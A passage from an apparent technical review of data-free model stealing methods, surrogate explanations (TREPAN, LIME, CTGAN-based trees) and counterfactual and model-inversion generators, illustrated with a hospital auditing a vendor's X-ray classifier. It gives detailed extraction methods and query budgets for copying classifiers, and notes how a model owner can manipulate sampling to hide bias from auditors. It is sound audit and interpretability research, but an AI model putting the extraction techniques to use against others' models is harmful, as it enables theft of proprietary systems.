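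This is probably because the gradients of the ordinary training loss with respect to the logits sum to zero over the classes, so training doesn't tend to raise or lower all the logits together. Without the correction, the recovered logits were off by 4 to 5 on average, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%.

The same trick would let a user estimate the density that Grathwohl and colleagues defined from the logits, but ordinary training doesn't fit that density to the data.

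### Main results and the dispute over MAZE

Truong's group copied a 34-layer network into an 18-layer one. On images of house numbers, the substitute reached 95.2% accuracy with 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the target. On CIFAR-10, it reached 88.1% with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the target.

Twenty million queries is 400 for every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set. A copy trained on photographs from CIFAR-100 had reached 93.5% accuracy with at most 50,000 different images. The query budgets exclude the queries used to tune the method's settings, and Truong and colleagues report that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings.

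MAZE, a method from Kariyappa and colleagues, has two very different published results on CIFAR-10. Truong's group tried to reproduce it from the paper and reports that Kariyappa's group declined to share its code.

| | MAZE, as first published | MAZE, as rerun by Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: substitute / target | 89.85% / 92.26% | 45.6% / 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: queries | 30 million | 20 million |
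| House numbers: substitute / target | 94.32% / 95.25% | 91.1% / 96.2% |
| House numbers: queries | 30 million | 2 million |

On house numbers, the two groups' results may agree. Kariyappa's group needed 1.25 million queries to reach 90% of the target's accuracy and about 5 million to reach 95%. The rerun reached 95% with 2 million, so it did at least as well as the original.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile. The smaller query budget may explain part of the gap, since Kariyappa's group also tried 20 million queries but needed 30 million to reach 90% of the target's accuracy. But the rerun reached only 48%. The KL divergence can't be the whole explanation either, because Truong's own method reached 76.7% with it. The target networks also differed, and training details that the paper left out may have differed too.

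The groups also disagree about how many directions are enough. Kariyappa and colleagues found that a single direction reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, while Truong and colleagues found it sufficient on CIFAR-10. Without a shared implementation, it is hard to tell which result would replicate. Later comparisons have nevertheless used the lower figure for MAZE. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) lists it at 45.6%, although Kariyappa and colleagues had reported 89.85%.

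### When the target returns only a label

Forward differences rely on small changes in the target's output. Changing an image by 0.001 almost never changes its most likely class, so with hard labels the two queries nearly always return the same answer. The loss may still change because the substitute's probabilities do, but the gradient estimate then reflects only the substitute.

Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, found that giving Truong's method hard labels reduced its accuracy from 88.1% to 68.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.2% to 48.9% on clothing. They got these hard-label results with the loss that suited the method better; the standard cross-entropy loss gave 56.4% on CIFAR-10.

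Sanyal and colleagues avoided the problem by giving up the search for disagreement. Their method, DFMS-HL (data-free model stealing with hard labels), keeps DeGAN's discriminator and diversity loss. It computes the diversity loss from the substitute's probabilities instead of the target's, so updating the generator requires no queries to the target.

The discriminator can learn from proxy data, but the researchers also made 50,000 pictures for it, showing triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles with random sizes and positions on a plain background. They then made textured versions with up to 100 shapes, and converted the pictures to greyscale.

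With these drawings and 8 million hard labels, the CIFAR-10 substitute reached 84.5% accuracy, against 95.6% for the target. Photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes raised this to 92.1%. Real images made a much larger difference for a CIFAR-100 target with 78.5% accuracy. Its substitute reached 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs and 43.6% with the drawings.

Beetham's group reran the method with drawings and obtained 79.6% on CIFAR-10, about five points below the published result for a similar target. For its rerun with probabilities, the group reported 88.5% in one table and 83.0% in another, compared with the 91.2% reported by Sanyal and colleagues. The ranking of these methods therefore depends partly on who ran them.

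### Two substitutes that disagree with each other

Beetham and colleagues found a way to keep the disagreement objective without estimating gradients through the target. They trained two substitutes, $S_1$ and $S_2$, on the same queries, and trained the generator to find images on which the two gave different answers. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|S_1(x)-S_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|S_1(x)-T(x)\| + \|S_2(x)-T(x)\|$$

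If the two substitutes differ by 6, at least one of them must differ from the target by 3 or more. The user has the weights of both substitutes, so the generator's gradient can be computed exactly without querying the target. With the same training schedule, the method uses 5/7 as many queries as Truong's. It also works when the target returns only hard labels, since the generator needs probabilities only from the substitutes.

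The inequality doesn't guarantee that the substitutes are right when they agree. If both call an image normal and the target calls it pneumonia, the left-hand side can be zero while both terms on the right are large. The generator then gets no reward for an image that would correct both substitutes. Different starting weights make the substitutes less likely to share mistakes, but they still can because they learn from the same images.

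When the target returned probabilities, the change raised accuracy from 88.1% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.2% to 91.2% on clothing. The gains were much larger with hard labels, from 68.4% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.9% to 80.5% on clothing. Beetham's group averaged the two substitutes' outputs when scoring them, which may account for some of the improvement, because averaging often improves accuracy by itself.

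DisGUIDE, a 2023 method, adds a reward for class balance and experience replay to this design. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CaBaGE*, then built on DisGUIDE with three changes:

- Eight generators share the work of producing each batch. The class-balance reward applies to them jointly, so one can make up for classes that another neglects.
- In each round, the generators produce 1,000 images, but the program sends only 250 to the target. It chooses equal numbers from each class where it can, preferring those on which the two substitutes disagree most.
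- The replay memory stores equal numbers of images from each class and tends to discard the ones that the substitutes find easy.

The table compares the accuracy of the substitutes. The second row gives the results for the drawn shapes. All the methods used 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 with probabilities. For the other columns, Truong's method and Dual Students used 20 million, and the rest used 8 million on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100.

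| Method | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 88.1% | 68.4% | 26.5% | 6.9% |
| DFMS, as published | 91.2% | 84.5% | – | 43.6% |
| Dual Students | 91.3% | 78.7% | 45.3% | 9.8% |
| DisGUIDE | 94.0% | 87.9% | 69.5% | 58.7% |
| CaBaGE | 94.4% | 89.3% | 76.0% | 64.5% |

The CIFAR-100 columns suggest that disagreement alone works poorly when there are many classes. Dual Students, which has no reward for class balance, had a hard-label result under 10%, while the three methods with such a reward reached between 44% and 65%. Beetham and colleagues attribute their method's difficulties on CIFAR-100 to the missing reward. DisGUIDE and CaBaGE also use replay, so the table doesn't show the effects of replay and class balance separately, but Sanyal's group found that the class-balance term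 added six points even on CIFAR-10.

When the target returned probabilities, CaBaGE's copy came within two percentage points of the target's 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. CaBaGE matched DisGUIDE's result there with 2.4 million queries, about a quarter as many as DisGUIDE used.

Its hard-label experiments also withheld the number of classes. The substitutes started without a fixed list of classes and gained a new output whenever the target returned a label they had not seen before. Beetham's group had already tried this setting on CIFAR-10, although Rosenthal's group calls it new. Beetham's group reached 75.0%, compared with 78.7% when the number of classes was known.

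### Getting more from each answer

*CaBaGE* also reports experiments with far fewer queries, which suggest that reusing old answers can matter as much as finding better images. In one comparison, Rosenthal and colleagues changed only the number of batches of stored images that DisGUIDE retrained on per round, from 3 to 12. For AlexNet targets, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 74.1% on handwritten digits and from 19.4% to 64.0% on house numbers. CaBaGE's three changes then raised these accuracies to 86.1% and 74.5%.

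Extra replay did not help with a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, where DisGUIDE's accuracy stayed at 11.35% in every run. This is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the substitute had probably learned to answer "1" every time. A class-balanced replay memory raised accuracy to 48.6%, presumably because it gave the rarer answers equal weight in training.

Selecting which images to query had a less consistent effect. In Rosenthal and colleagues' table, adding selection to the other two components raised average accuracy in seven of the thirteen settings and lowered it in six, although they conclude that each of the three components improves accuracy.

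Comparing methods by query budget also requires some care. Rosenthal's group found that the published code for IDEAL, a method designed for small budgets, sends the target several altered versions of each image but counts them as one query. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the true number of queries was 162 times the stated number.

None of these methods learns much about complex photographs from few queries. With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE's CIFAR-10 substitutes were 33.4% accurate for one target and 26.0% for another. By comparison, the substitute that Shi and colleagues made in 2025 from Stable Diffusion images was 80.6% accurate before they had queried the target.

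### What the generated images show

Truong and colleagues published four images that their generator produced near the end of a CIFAR-10 run, and saw no similarity between them and the training photographs. MAZE-PD's images, unlike MAZE's, contained recognisable objects, which probably came from the 100 real examples MAZE-PD used.

The mix of classes in the generated images is also a poor guide to the mix in the training data. CIFAR-10 has the same number of photographs in every class, but Beetham and colleagues found that their generator produced some classes less often than others, and that the same classes were rare in repeated runs. They describe these classes as harder to generate. If the hospital's generator produced few images that the classifier labelled "effusion", the staff could not conclude that effusions were rare in the vendor's collection.

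Beetham and colleagues found better evidence that such images reveal the target's decision boundaries. They made tiny changes to real test photographs to make a substitute misclassify them, then checked whether the target misclassified them too. The target misclassified 91% of the photographs when the substitute was trained with Dual Students, but only 55% when it was a separate model trained on the target's own training data. Near real photographs, the Dual Students substitute's boundaries were apparently closer to the target's than the separate model's were.

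The disagreement objective accounts for only part of the result. The figure was 82% for a substitute from Sanyal's method with probabilities, whose generator doesn't look for disagreement. Much of the information probably comes from the target's answers to millions of unusual images, however the generator chooses them.

It is also unclear how close the generated images are to class boundaries. Beetham and colleagues say they are designed to be near them, which is plausible when two substitutes trained on hard labels disagree. But the one-feature example shows that the generator may do better far from any boundary when the loss is L1 on logits.

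The images from a disagreement generator depend on the substitute as well as the target. If the hospital started again with a different substitute, that substitute would make different errors, and the generator would produce different images. An image that received a high reward early in training might receive none an hour later because the substitute had changed, even though the X-ray classifier had not. The staff could use the images to improve the substitute, but an unusual feature in one of them might reflect a temporary mistake in the substitute and have no connection to the vendor's patients.

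## Interpretable surrogates trained on generated data

To explain the X-ray classifier, the staff would train a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, on the labelled data. A reader can understand a tree only if its features are meaningful, which single pixels are not, so most of this research uses tabular data. Suppose the hospital also runs a black-box model that predicts diabetes from age, glucose, blood pressure and similar measurements.

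The simplest method is to replace the true labels in a set of records with the target's predictions and train an ordinary decision tree on the result. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, builds its global surrogates this way. For a local surrogate, which covers only the neighbourhood of one case, it first generates records around that case.

As the tree grows, each new split is based on fewer records. If 1,000 records enter at the top and every split is even, a node five levels down has about 31. But the target model can label any record, so one can generate more records for that node.

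### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did this with an algorithm called TREPAN. It needs only the target's answers, but it also uses the target's training data:

1. TREPAN estimates the distribution of each feature separately from the training data, with frequency counts for categories and a smoothed curve for continuous values.
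2. At each node, it collects the training examples that satisfy all the splits above, then generates more until it has at least 1,000. At a node for patients over 50 with glucose above 120, it draws age from the part of the age distribution above 50, glucose from the part above 120, and every other feature from its full distribution.
3. The target labels all of these records.
4. TREPAN chooses the split with the best *gain ratio*, which is the reduction in entropy divided by the entropy of the split itself. It then tries to extend the split into an *m-of-n* test, such as "at least two of: glucose above 140, age above 50, blood pressure above 90".
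5. It moves to the node with the highest value of $\text{reach}\times(1-\text{fidelity})$, where reach is the share of examples that get to the node. A node with 40% of the examples and 90% agreement scores 0.04, so it comes before one with 5% of the examples and 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

The tree stops growing at 15 internal nodes, or earlier if every remaining node almost certainly contains a single class.

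Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small networks with at most 40 hidden units, using real examples held out from training. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the true labels. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeats. It is the share of examples that both models get wrong, divided by the network's error rate. With two classes, the share that both get wrong is (1 + fidelity − network accuracy − tree accuracy) / 2.

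| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's mistakes that TREPAN repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and on protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5's. However, the DNA trees would be of limited use for explaining the network's mistakes. The promoter tree agreed with the network on 86% of all examples but on only 40% of those it misclassified.

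Step 2 draws each feature independently, so it loses the relationships between features, except those the splits impose. A fuller version of TREPAN partly corrects this by re-estimating the feature distributions at each node from the training examples that reach it, if those distributions differ enough from the ones higher up the tree.

### A mixture of normal distributions

Two decades later, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) used a richer model of the inputs, a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the training data. The features are independent within each component, but the components can represent different kinds of patient.

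Suppose the path to a node requires each feature $x_i$ to lie between $s_i$ and $t_i$. The algorithm first recalculates how likely each component is under these limits. Let $w_j$ be the original weight of component $j$, and $P_j(s_i\le x_i\le t_i)$ the probability that a record from that component meets the limits on feature $i$. The new weight is

$$w_j^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; w_j \prod_i P_j(s_i\le x_i\le t_i)$$

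The algorithm then picks a component with these weights and draws each feature from that component's normal distribution, cut off at the limits.

For example, two equally common components might have mean glucose levels of 100 and 150, with standard deviations of 15 and 30 respectively. At a node that requires glucose above 130, 97% of the new records would come from the second component, with ages and weights typical of that component. TREPAN's basic version would draw age and weight independently of glucose.

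The target labels the new records, and the algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the *Gini impurity*. For a node where class $k$ has share $p_k$, the impurity is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when all the records have the same label and 0.5 when they are divided evenly between two classes. The impurity left after a split is the average of the two branches' impurities, weighted by their shares of the records.

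Bastani and colleagues limited the trees to 31 nodes and measured fidelity on held-out records with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Their trees scored between 0.913 and 0.957 on three classification tasks involving breast cancer and the origin of wines. Trees from CART, a standard algorithm that learns from the relabelled training data alone, scored between 0.890 and 0.945. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), a longer paper by the same researchers, reports a larger gain on a prostate cancer dataset of only 97 patients. With a random forest as the target, their tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818.

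They also proved that with enough generated samples the tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited draws from the fitted mixture. More queries remove the random variation in the splits but don't correct errors in the mixture itself.

Even so, such a tree can lead to real findings. The longer paper explains a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from the medical records of 578 patients. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several seemingly unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on prevention. The researchers then confirmed that the pattern existed in both the forest and the patient data. Such checks are needed because a surrogate's branch is only a hypothesis about the target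 model until someone tests it on that model.

### What a GAN would replace

Both papers separate the model of the inputs from the procedure that builds the tree, so a GAN could replace the input model without changing that procedure. Bastani and colleagues call for more expressive input distributions in future work. A GAN is an obvious candidate because it can learn relationships between features that a mixture of distributions with independent features would need many components to approximate.

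The GAN would need complete records, and the hospital lacks the training data that TREPAN and the mixture use. If the hospital used its own patients' records as proxy data, the tree would describe how the target behaves on similar patients.

The GAN would also have to produce records for a particular node. With separate distributions or a mixture, one can calculate how to sample within the node's limits. A GAN provides samples without a density, so the simplest option is *rejection sampling*, which generates records from the whole distribution and discards those that don't satisfy the splits. The older born-again trees method does this, and Bastani and colleagues found that it could not generate enough records deep in the tree. They also built ten trees with each method and compared corresponding nodes. With 20,000 samples, 67% of the nodes matched using their method, compared with 25% for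 born-again trees.

Rejection sampling may be less of a problem with a fast generator. If one record in 1,000 reaches a node, getting 1,000 records takes a million draws. At the speed Patir and colleagues measured on income data, that would take 40 seconds. It would use only 1,000 queries to the target, because the program can discard the other records first. Mode collapse is harder to work around, because rejection sampling can't supply a kind of patient that the generator never produces.

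### Explaining one prediction

A doctor may only want to know why the model gave a particular patient a high risk. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It generates records around the patient's, queries the target on them, and fits a simple linear model. For a case $x$, a target $f$ and a surrogate $e$, LIME minimises

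$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-e(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

plus a penalty for complexity. The sum runs over the generated records $z$, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ from the patient's record grows. The coefficients of $e$ are the explanation.

For tabular data, LIME typically adds separate normal noise to each feature, using that feature's standard deviation. Many of the resulting records are implausible. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 120 over 80 and the two readings have standard deviations of 20 and 12 across patients, the lower reading would exceed the upper one in about 4% of the generated records, which is physically impossible. LIME's weights don't remove these records, since they depend only on distance from the original record.

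A GAN for tables can produce more realistic neighbours. The usual choice is CTGAN (conditional tabular GAN), published in 2019, which handles numbers and categories separately. Its generator takes a latent vector and a second vector that selects a category, so a user can request only records of smokers, for example.

In *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, Lahiri and Edakunni (2020) train a new CTGAN for each case on its nearest neighbours in the training data (20 in their main tests). They use it to generate 500 records, which they label with the target model. The surrogate is a *linear model tree*, a small decision tree with a linear or logistic regression in each leaf. It gives a rule for the region around the case and the coefficients that apply there.

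On a loan dataset, one applicant fell in a leaf defined by more than 3.5 recently opened accounts and credit use of at most 81.4%. The leaf for higher credit use had different leading features, and a single linear model could not show this change.

Twenty records are very few for training a GAN, particularly when each loan has 75 features. The researchers trained each surrogate on the records from its own method and measured its fidelity on both sets. The target models were random forests.

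| Dataset | Linear model tree, on CTGAN records | Linear model tree, on LIME records | LIME's linear model, on LIME records | LIME's linear model, on CTGAN records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 74% | 89% | 72% |
| Breast cancer | 99% | 62% | 93% | 91% |
| Banknotes | 99% | 81% | 88% | 97% |
| Diabetes | 98% | 79% | 90% | 83% |

Lahiri and Edakunni argue that the linear model generalised better to CTGAN's records than the tree did to LIME's because CTGAN's records are less noisy and represent the neighbourhood better. Another explanation is that LIME's records may cover a wide region that contains most of CTGAN's. The linear model would then be tested mostly inside the region it was fitted to, and the tree mostly outside it. Fidelity on the real patients nearest to each case would have been a better test of which records were more representative.

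Much of the high fidelity comes from the surrogate rather than the GAN. When trained on LIME's records, the linear model tree still reached 97% to 99% fidelity, compared with 88% to 93% for the linear model. In a test of complete systems on three other datasets, the GAN-based method reached 95% to 97%. LORE, an earlier method that generates records with a genetic algorithm and uses an ordinary decision tree as the surrogate, reached 99% on all three.

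One experiment tested explanations of shallow decision trees, where the researchers could see which features had determined each prediction. They measured what share of these features each explanation ranked in its top half. The CTGAN method found 75% on breast cancer and 82% on heart disease, compared with 72% and 81% for LIME. On diabetes, the CTGAN method found 82% and LIME found 98%. These results are weak support for the idea that more realistic samples give better explanations.

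### When realism clearly helps

Realistic samples matter more if the target might behave differently on unrealistic ones. Researchers showed in 2019 that a model's owner could exploit LIME's sampling to hide bias from an auditor. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, tested CTGAN as a defence. They trained it once on the whole dataset, generated records with the same categories as the case being explained, and used its discriminator to discard the least realistic.

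The targets' outputs for real-looking cases depended only on a sensitive feature, such as race. The table gives the share of explanations that correctly ranked this feature first.

| Dataset | LIME | CTGAN with filter | CTGAN with filter, owner has the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Crime by community | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

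The improvement is substantial on the first two datasets. On the third, which has 100 features, the defence rarely ranked the sensitive feature first but ranked it in the top ten in 84% of cases, compared with 9% for LIME. The generated records must still have varied in the categories they were supposed to match, because no surrogate could detect the effect of race if every record shared the defendant's race.

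Later work has also tried other ways of choosing samples. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2022) found higher fidelity when the generated records respected causal links between features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combined a different sampling method with a non-linear surrogate and had significantly lower error than LIME on all its datasets, although changing both at once makes it hard to tell which mattered more. According to *ABLE* (2025), the quality of a local linear model depends significantly on the sampled points. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still used the old approach, running LIME with 200 normally distributed samples per case.

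### One model, two explanations

A more basic problem is that an explanation depends on the samples even when every sample is realistic, and better sampling can't remove this dependence. Suppose a target model answers "yes" only if conditions A and B both hold. In one population, A holds for 50% of people and B, independently, for 90%.

Splitting on A sends half the records to a branch where the answer is always "no". In the other half, 90% of the answers are "yes", so the impurity is $1-0.9^2-0.1^2=0.18$, and the weighted impurity is $0.5\times0.18=0.09$. Splitting on B sends 10% of the records to the pure branch and leaves 90% in a branch where the answers are evenly divided, so the weighted impurity is $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. The algorithm therefore puts A at the root. If the frequencies were swapped, it would put B there, even though the model is unchanged.

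If A has frequency $a$ and B has frequency $b$, splitting on A leaves an impurity of $2ab(1-b)$ and splitting on B leaves $2ab(1-a)$, so the rarer condition always becomes the root.

Other measures of importance change too. In the best linear surrogate, the coefficient of A equals the frequency of B, and the coefficient of B equals the frequency of A. Permutation importance also reverses.

| | A in 50%, B in 90% | A in 90%, B in 50% |
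|---|---|---|
| Root of the tree | A | B |
| Linear coefficients of A and B | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Answers that change when A is shuffled | 45% | 9% |
| Answers that change when B is shuffled | 9% | 45% |
| Fidelity of the one-split tree "yes if A" | 95% | 55% |

Both two-level trees, one starting with A and the other with B, agree with the target on every possible input, so fidelity can't show which is the better explanation. If the tree can have only one split, the choice between A and B also affects fidelity. A tree with excellent fidelity in the first population does little better than chance in the second.

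Bastani et al. and Patir et al. both treat a feature's height in the tree as a sign of its importance. The example shows that height depends partly on the samples, which is why glucose at the root of the diabetes tree was weak evidence about the target. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) proved for a simple setting that whoever chooses the samples can push a discriminatory split below the levels that a regulator inspects.

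### Choosing a population

One can reply that the explanation should depend on the population. If 90% of the hospital's patients satisfy B, then A determines the result for most of them, and a doctor with time for one question should ask about A. A small tree can't describe the target equally well for all inputs, so it makes sense to use its few branches on inputs that are common among the patients.

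The reply seems right for a hospital that knows its patients, but the tree then describes how the target behaves on one population, not the target alone. It may be wrong when another clinic uses the target. It may also omit a rule that affects a rare group, since that group contributes little to the average impurity.

Realistic samples also make it harder to separate a feature's effect from the effects of others that vary with it. Suppose a target uses only A, which half the patients have, and a third condition, C, matches A in 95% of patients. Among realistic records, the target outputs "yes" for 95% of patients with C and 5% of those without it, a difference of 90 points for a feature it does not use. If the program draws A and C independently, the difference disappears, but half the records will have one condition without the other, as only 5% of patients do.

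This affects one of the results in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*. For models that predict students' grades, the researchers subtracted the average prediction for female students from that for male students. Gender appeared in the trees for seven of the ten models, and the gap across those seven averaged 0.49 points out of 20. The researchers describe this gap as the effect of changing the gender label, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. Changing only the gender in each record and averaging the change in the prediction would measure the effect directly. The longer paper uses a calculation of this kind to estimate how the predicted diabetes risk changes if a smoker quits.

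The longer paper also shows how differences between models can be confused with differences between populations. It compares trees for two healthcare providers, which contain different diagnoses. At one provider, 30% of patients had a diagnosis of unspecified high blood lipids and 2% had the mixed type, while at the other the figures were 18% and 19%. But each tree explains a forest trained on that provider's patients, so both the forest and the samples differ. Running each forest on the other provider's patients would show how much of the difference between the trees came from the forests.

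If hospital staff do not know the relevant population, such as the vendor's patients, they can still name the distribution behind each explanation, for example "records that a CTGAN generated from our own inpatients in 2025". They can then change that distribution while leaving the target unchanged, by giving children more weight, drawing the features independently, or using another hospital's records, and report which statements still hold.

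In the example with A and B, "the answer is 'no' whenever A is absent" and "if B holds, the answer depends on A" remain true after the swap, but "A matters more than B" does not. The first two statements describe the target's answers to particular inputs, not an average over a population. The staff can also test them directly, for example by generating many varied records without A and looking for a "yes".

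*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) builds some of this variation into training. It uses adversarial training to produce surrogates that still match the target when the distribution shifts, and in its experiments they were far more robust than those from other methods. However, such tests cover only the shifts that someone thought to include, so a rule that holds for every population the hospital tried could still fail for a kind of patient that none of its generators produced.

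## What generated examples show about a model and its training data

A surrogate describes the target with rules, but the hospital staff could also look directly at the generated inputs, as they might look through typical cases. Suppose most of the generated images that the classifier confidently labels "pneumonia" show a breathing tube as well as cloudy lungs. The staff might conclude that the classifier responds to tubes, or that many of the vendor's pneumonia patients had them. The images support the first conclusion much more strongly than the second.

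### Searching for exemplars

An *exemplar* is an input that represents what a model associates with a class. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) generates exemplars by searching a fixed generator's latent vectors. The search is nearly the same as in Black-Box Ripper, which the same group developed, so it needs only the target's probabilities. The main difference is that each change to a vector combines random noise with the vector's previous change, so a vector that has been improving tends to keep moving in the same direction. Including the previous change reduced the average number of queries by 19%.

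In all 1,000 runs against a facial expression classifier, the search reached 95% confidence, using 263 queries on average. Gradient descent, which needs white-box access, failed in 45 runs. However, the classifier was only 67.4% accurate on real test photographs, so its confidence in the exemplars does not show that it recognises expressions reliably.

The realism of the faces depended on the generator. A VAE produced realistic faces even when it and the classifier were trained on different photographs. It also produced surprised faces after the researchers removed that class from its training data. A GAN seemed to produce realistic faces only when it shared the classifier's training data, although in a further test a GAN trained on high-quality celebrity portraits also did so. The classifier received those portraits only as small grey images, so their colours and fine detail must have come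 from the generator. The researchers judged realism themselves and ran no user study.

For tabular data, the target was a random forest that used US census records to predict whether a person had a high income. The two published high-income exemplars are married men with advanced degrees who work 64 and 84 hours a week. The low-income exemplars are a 28-year-old man born in Mexico who left school early and a 19-year-old woman born in the United States, both of whom work part-time.

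Barbalau's group concluded that age, education and working hours influence the forest most, and that the forest seems biased against Mexicans. The evidence for bias is weak, because one of the two low-income exemplars was born in the United States. Changing only the country of birth in real records would test for this bias directly.

The generated examples were most informative for text. The target network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. It confidently classified "it a good movie but it not worth a watch" as positive and "the film is not that bad" as negative, apparently because it responded to words such as "good" and "bad" and ignored the negation. Readers can see this mistake from the sentences alone, but the researchers selected the examples they published, so these don't show how often the network makes it.

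### Exaggerating a feature step by step

An exemplar doesn't show which of its features mattered. A *counterfactual* is more specific, because it is an altered version of one input that gets a different answer. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator to produce a whole series of altered images, moving gradually from one answer to the other. An encoder turns a real image $x$ into a latent vector, and the generator uses this to produce an image $x_\delta$ for which the target's probability $f$ should change by a requested amount $\delta$:

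$$f(x_\delta)\approx f(x)+\delta$$

One part of the loss uses a discriminator to keep the images realistic, and a second penalises departures from the requested probability. A third requires the generator to reproduce the original image when $\delta=0$ and to recover it from an altered version.

Training requires the gradient of the target's output with respect to its input, which is more than black-box access, although the paper calls the target a black box. Training also requires many real images. The experiments used about 200,000 celebrity photographs and 224,000 chest X-rays.

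The X-ray classifier detected cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. As the requested probability rose, the heart in the generated images grew, which fits the definition of the disease. However, Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their generator struggled to preserve the collar bones and breast anatomy. They also used the encoder's latent vectors to check whether each original image was closer to its own altered version than to altered versions of other people's images. This was true for 88% of smiling faces but only 28% of X-rays.

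Realism also brings back the problem of features that vary together. If patients with large hearts tend to be older, a realistic series may show the patient getting older as the heart gets larger, even if the classifier uses only heart size. The reconstruction term in the loss limits such changes but doesn't rule them out.

The researchers showed pairs of images to online workers, with eight votes per question. When the images came from opposite ends of a series, the majority correctly chose the younger face in 94% of pairs and the bigger smile in 89.5%. For pairs that could be closer together, the figures were 73% and 66%. In a second task, workers chose which of four features was changing in a series. They were right for 99% of the series that changed smiles, 87% for beards, 72% for age and 50% for fringes. Guessing would give 25%.

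### Separating the features

*DISSECT* (2021) points out that Progressive Exaggeration finds only one way to change the target's answer. If a cat-and-dog classifier uses both ears and pupils, its series of images changes them together. StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style* (2021), looks for separate features. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose images depend on a long list of numbers called *style coordinates*, many of which control a single visible feature.

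The training program gives the generator the target's output for a real image and trains it to reproduce the image. It penalises any difference between the target's outputs for the original and the reproduction, so the generator has to preserve details that affect those outputs. A separate search then shifts each style coordinate up and down and records the average change in the target's logits. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which that effect was large, and repeats the process with the remaining images. The search uses only the target's outputs, but training requires real images and gradients through the target.

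The table shows how often changing up to ten of the chosen coordinates reversed the target's answer. The last column gives the results of the same search on a generator trained without the target.

| Task | Target used in training | Target not used |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
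| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary GAN already had coordinates for the relevant features of faces, so the target model only had to select among them. The relevant signs in retinas are small, and the generator produced only healthy eyes without guidance from the target model.

In the user study, participants saw two animations of a feature and picked which of two others showed the same feature. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 65% to 91% for features chosen by an earlier method. When other participants described the top feature for age in their own words, all of them wrote "glasses". These results show that people can recognise the features, but not whether seeing them helps people predict the target model's output for a new image, which would be a stricter test of an explanation.

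Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, generated counterfactuals for heart traces and census records as well as images. *CounteRGAN* (2020) includes a version for targets whose gradients are unknown, which would suit the hospital better. Researchers have since also used other generative methods. *LeapFactual* (2025), for example, uses flow matching, a technique related to diffusion.

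### What model inversion has recovered

Privacy researchers use similar generators for model inversion, which Haim's team tested as a comparison method. Model inversion tends to produce typical images of a class, and how much these reveal about the people in the training data depends on the class. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical image shows that person's features. In the X-ray classifier, the "pneumonia" class covers thousands of patients, and a typical image may resemble none of them.

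In *GAMIN*, Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019) trained a generator and a substitute model together, with only black-box access to the target model and no real data. They trained on the target's outputs for artificial inputs and tested the method on five classifiers of handwritten digits. They then cleaned up and combined the generated images for each digit, and asked 13 people which digit they saw.

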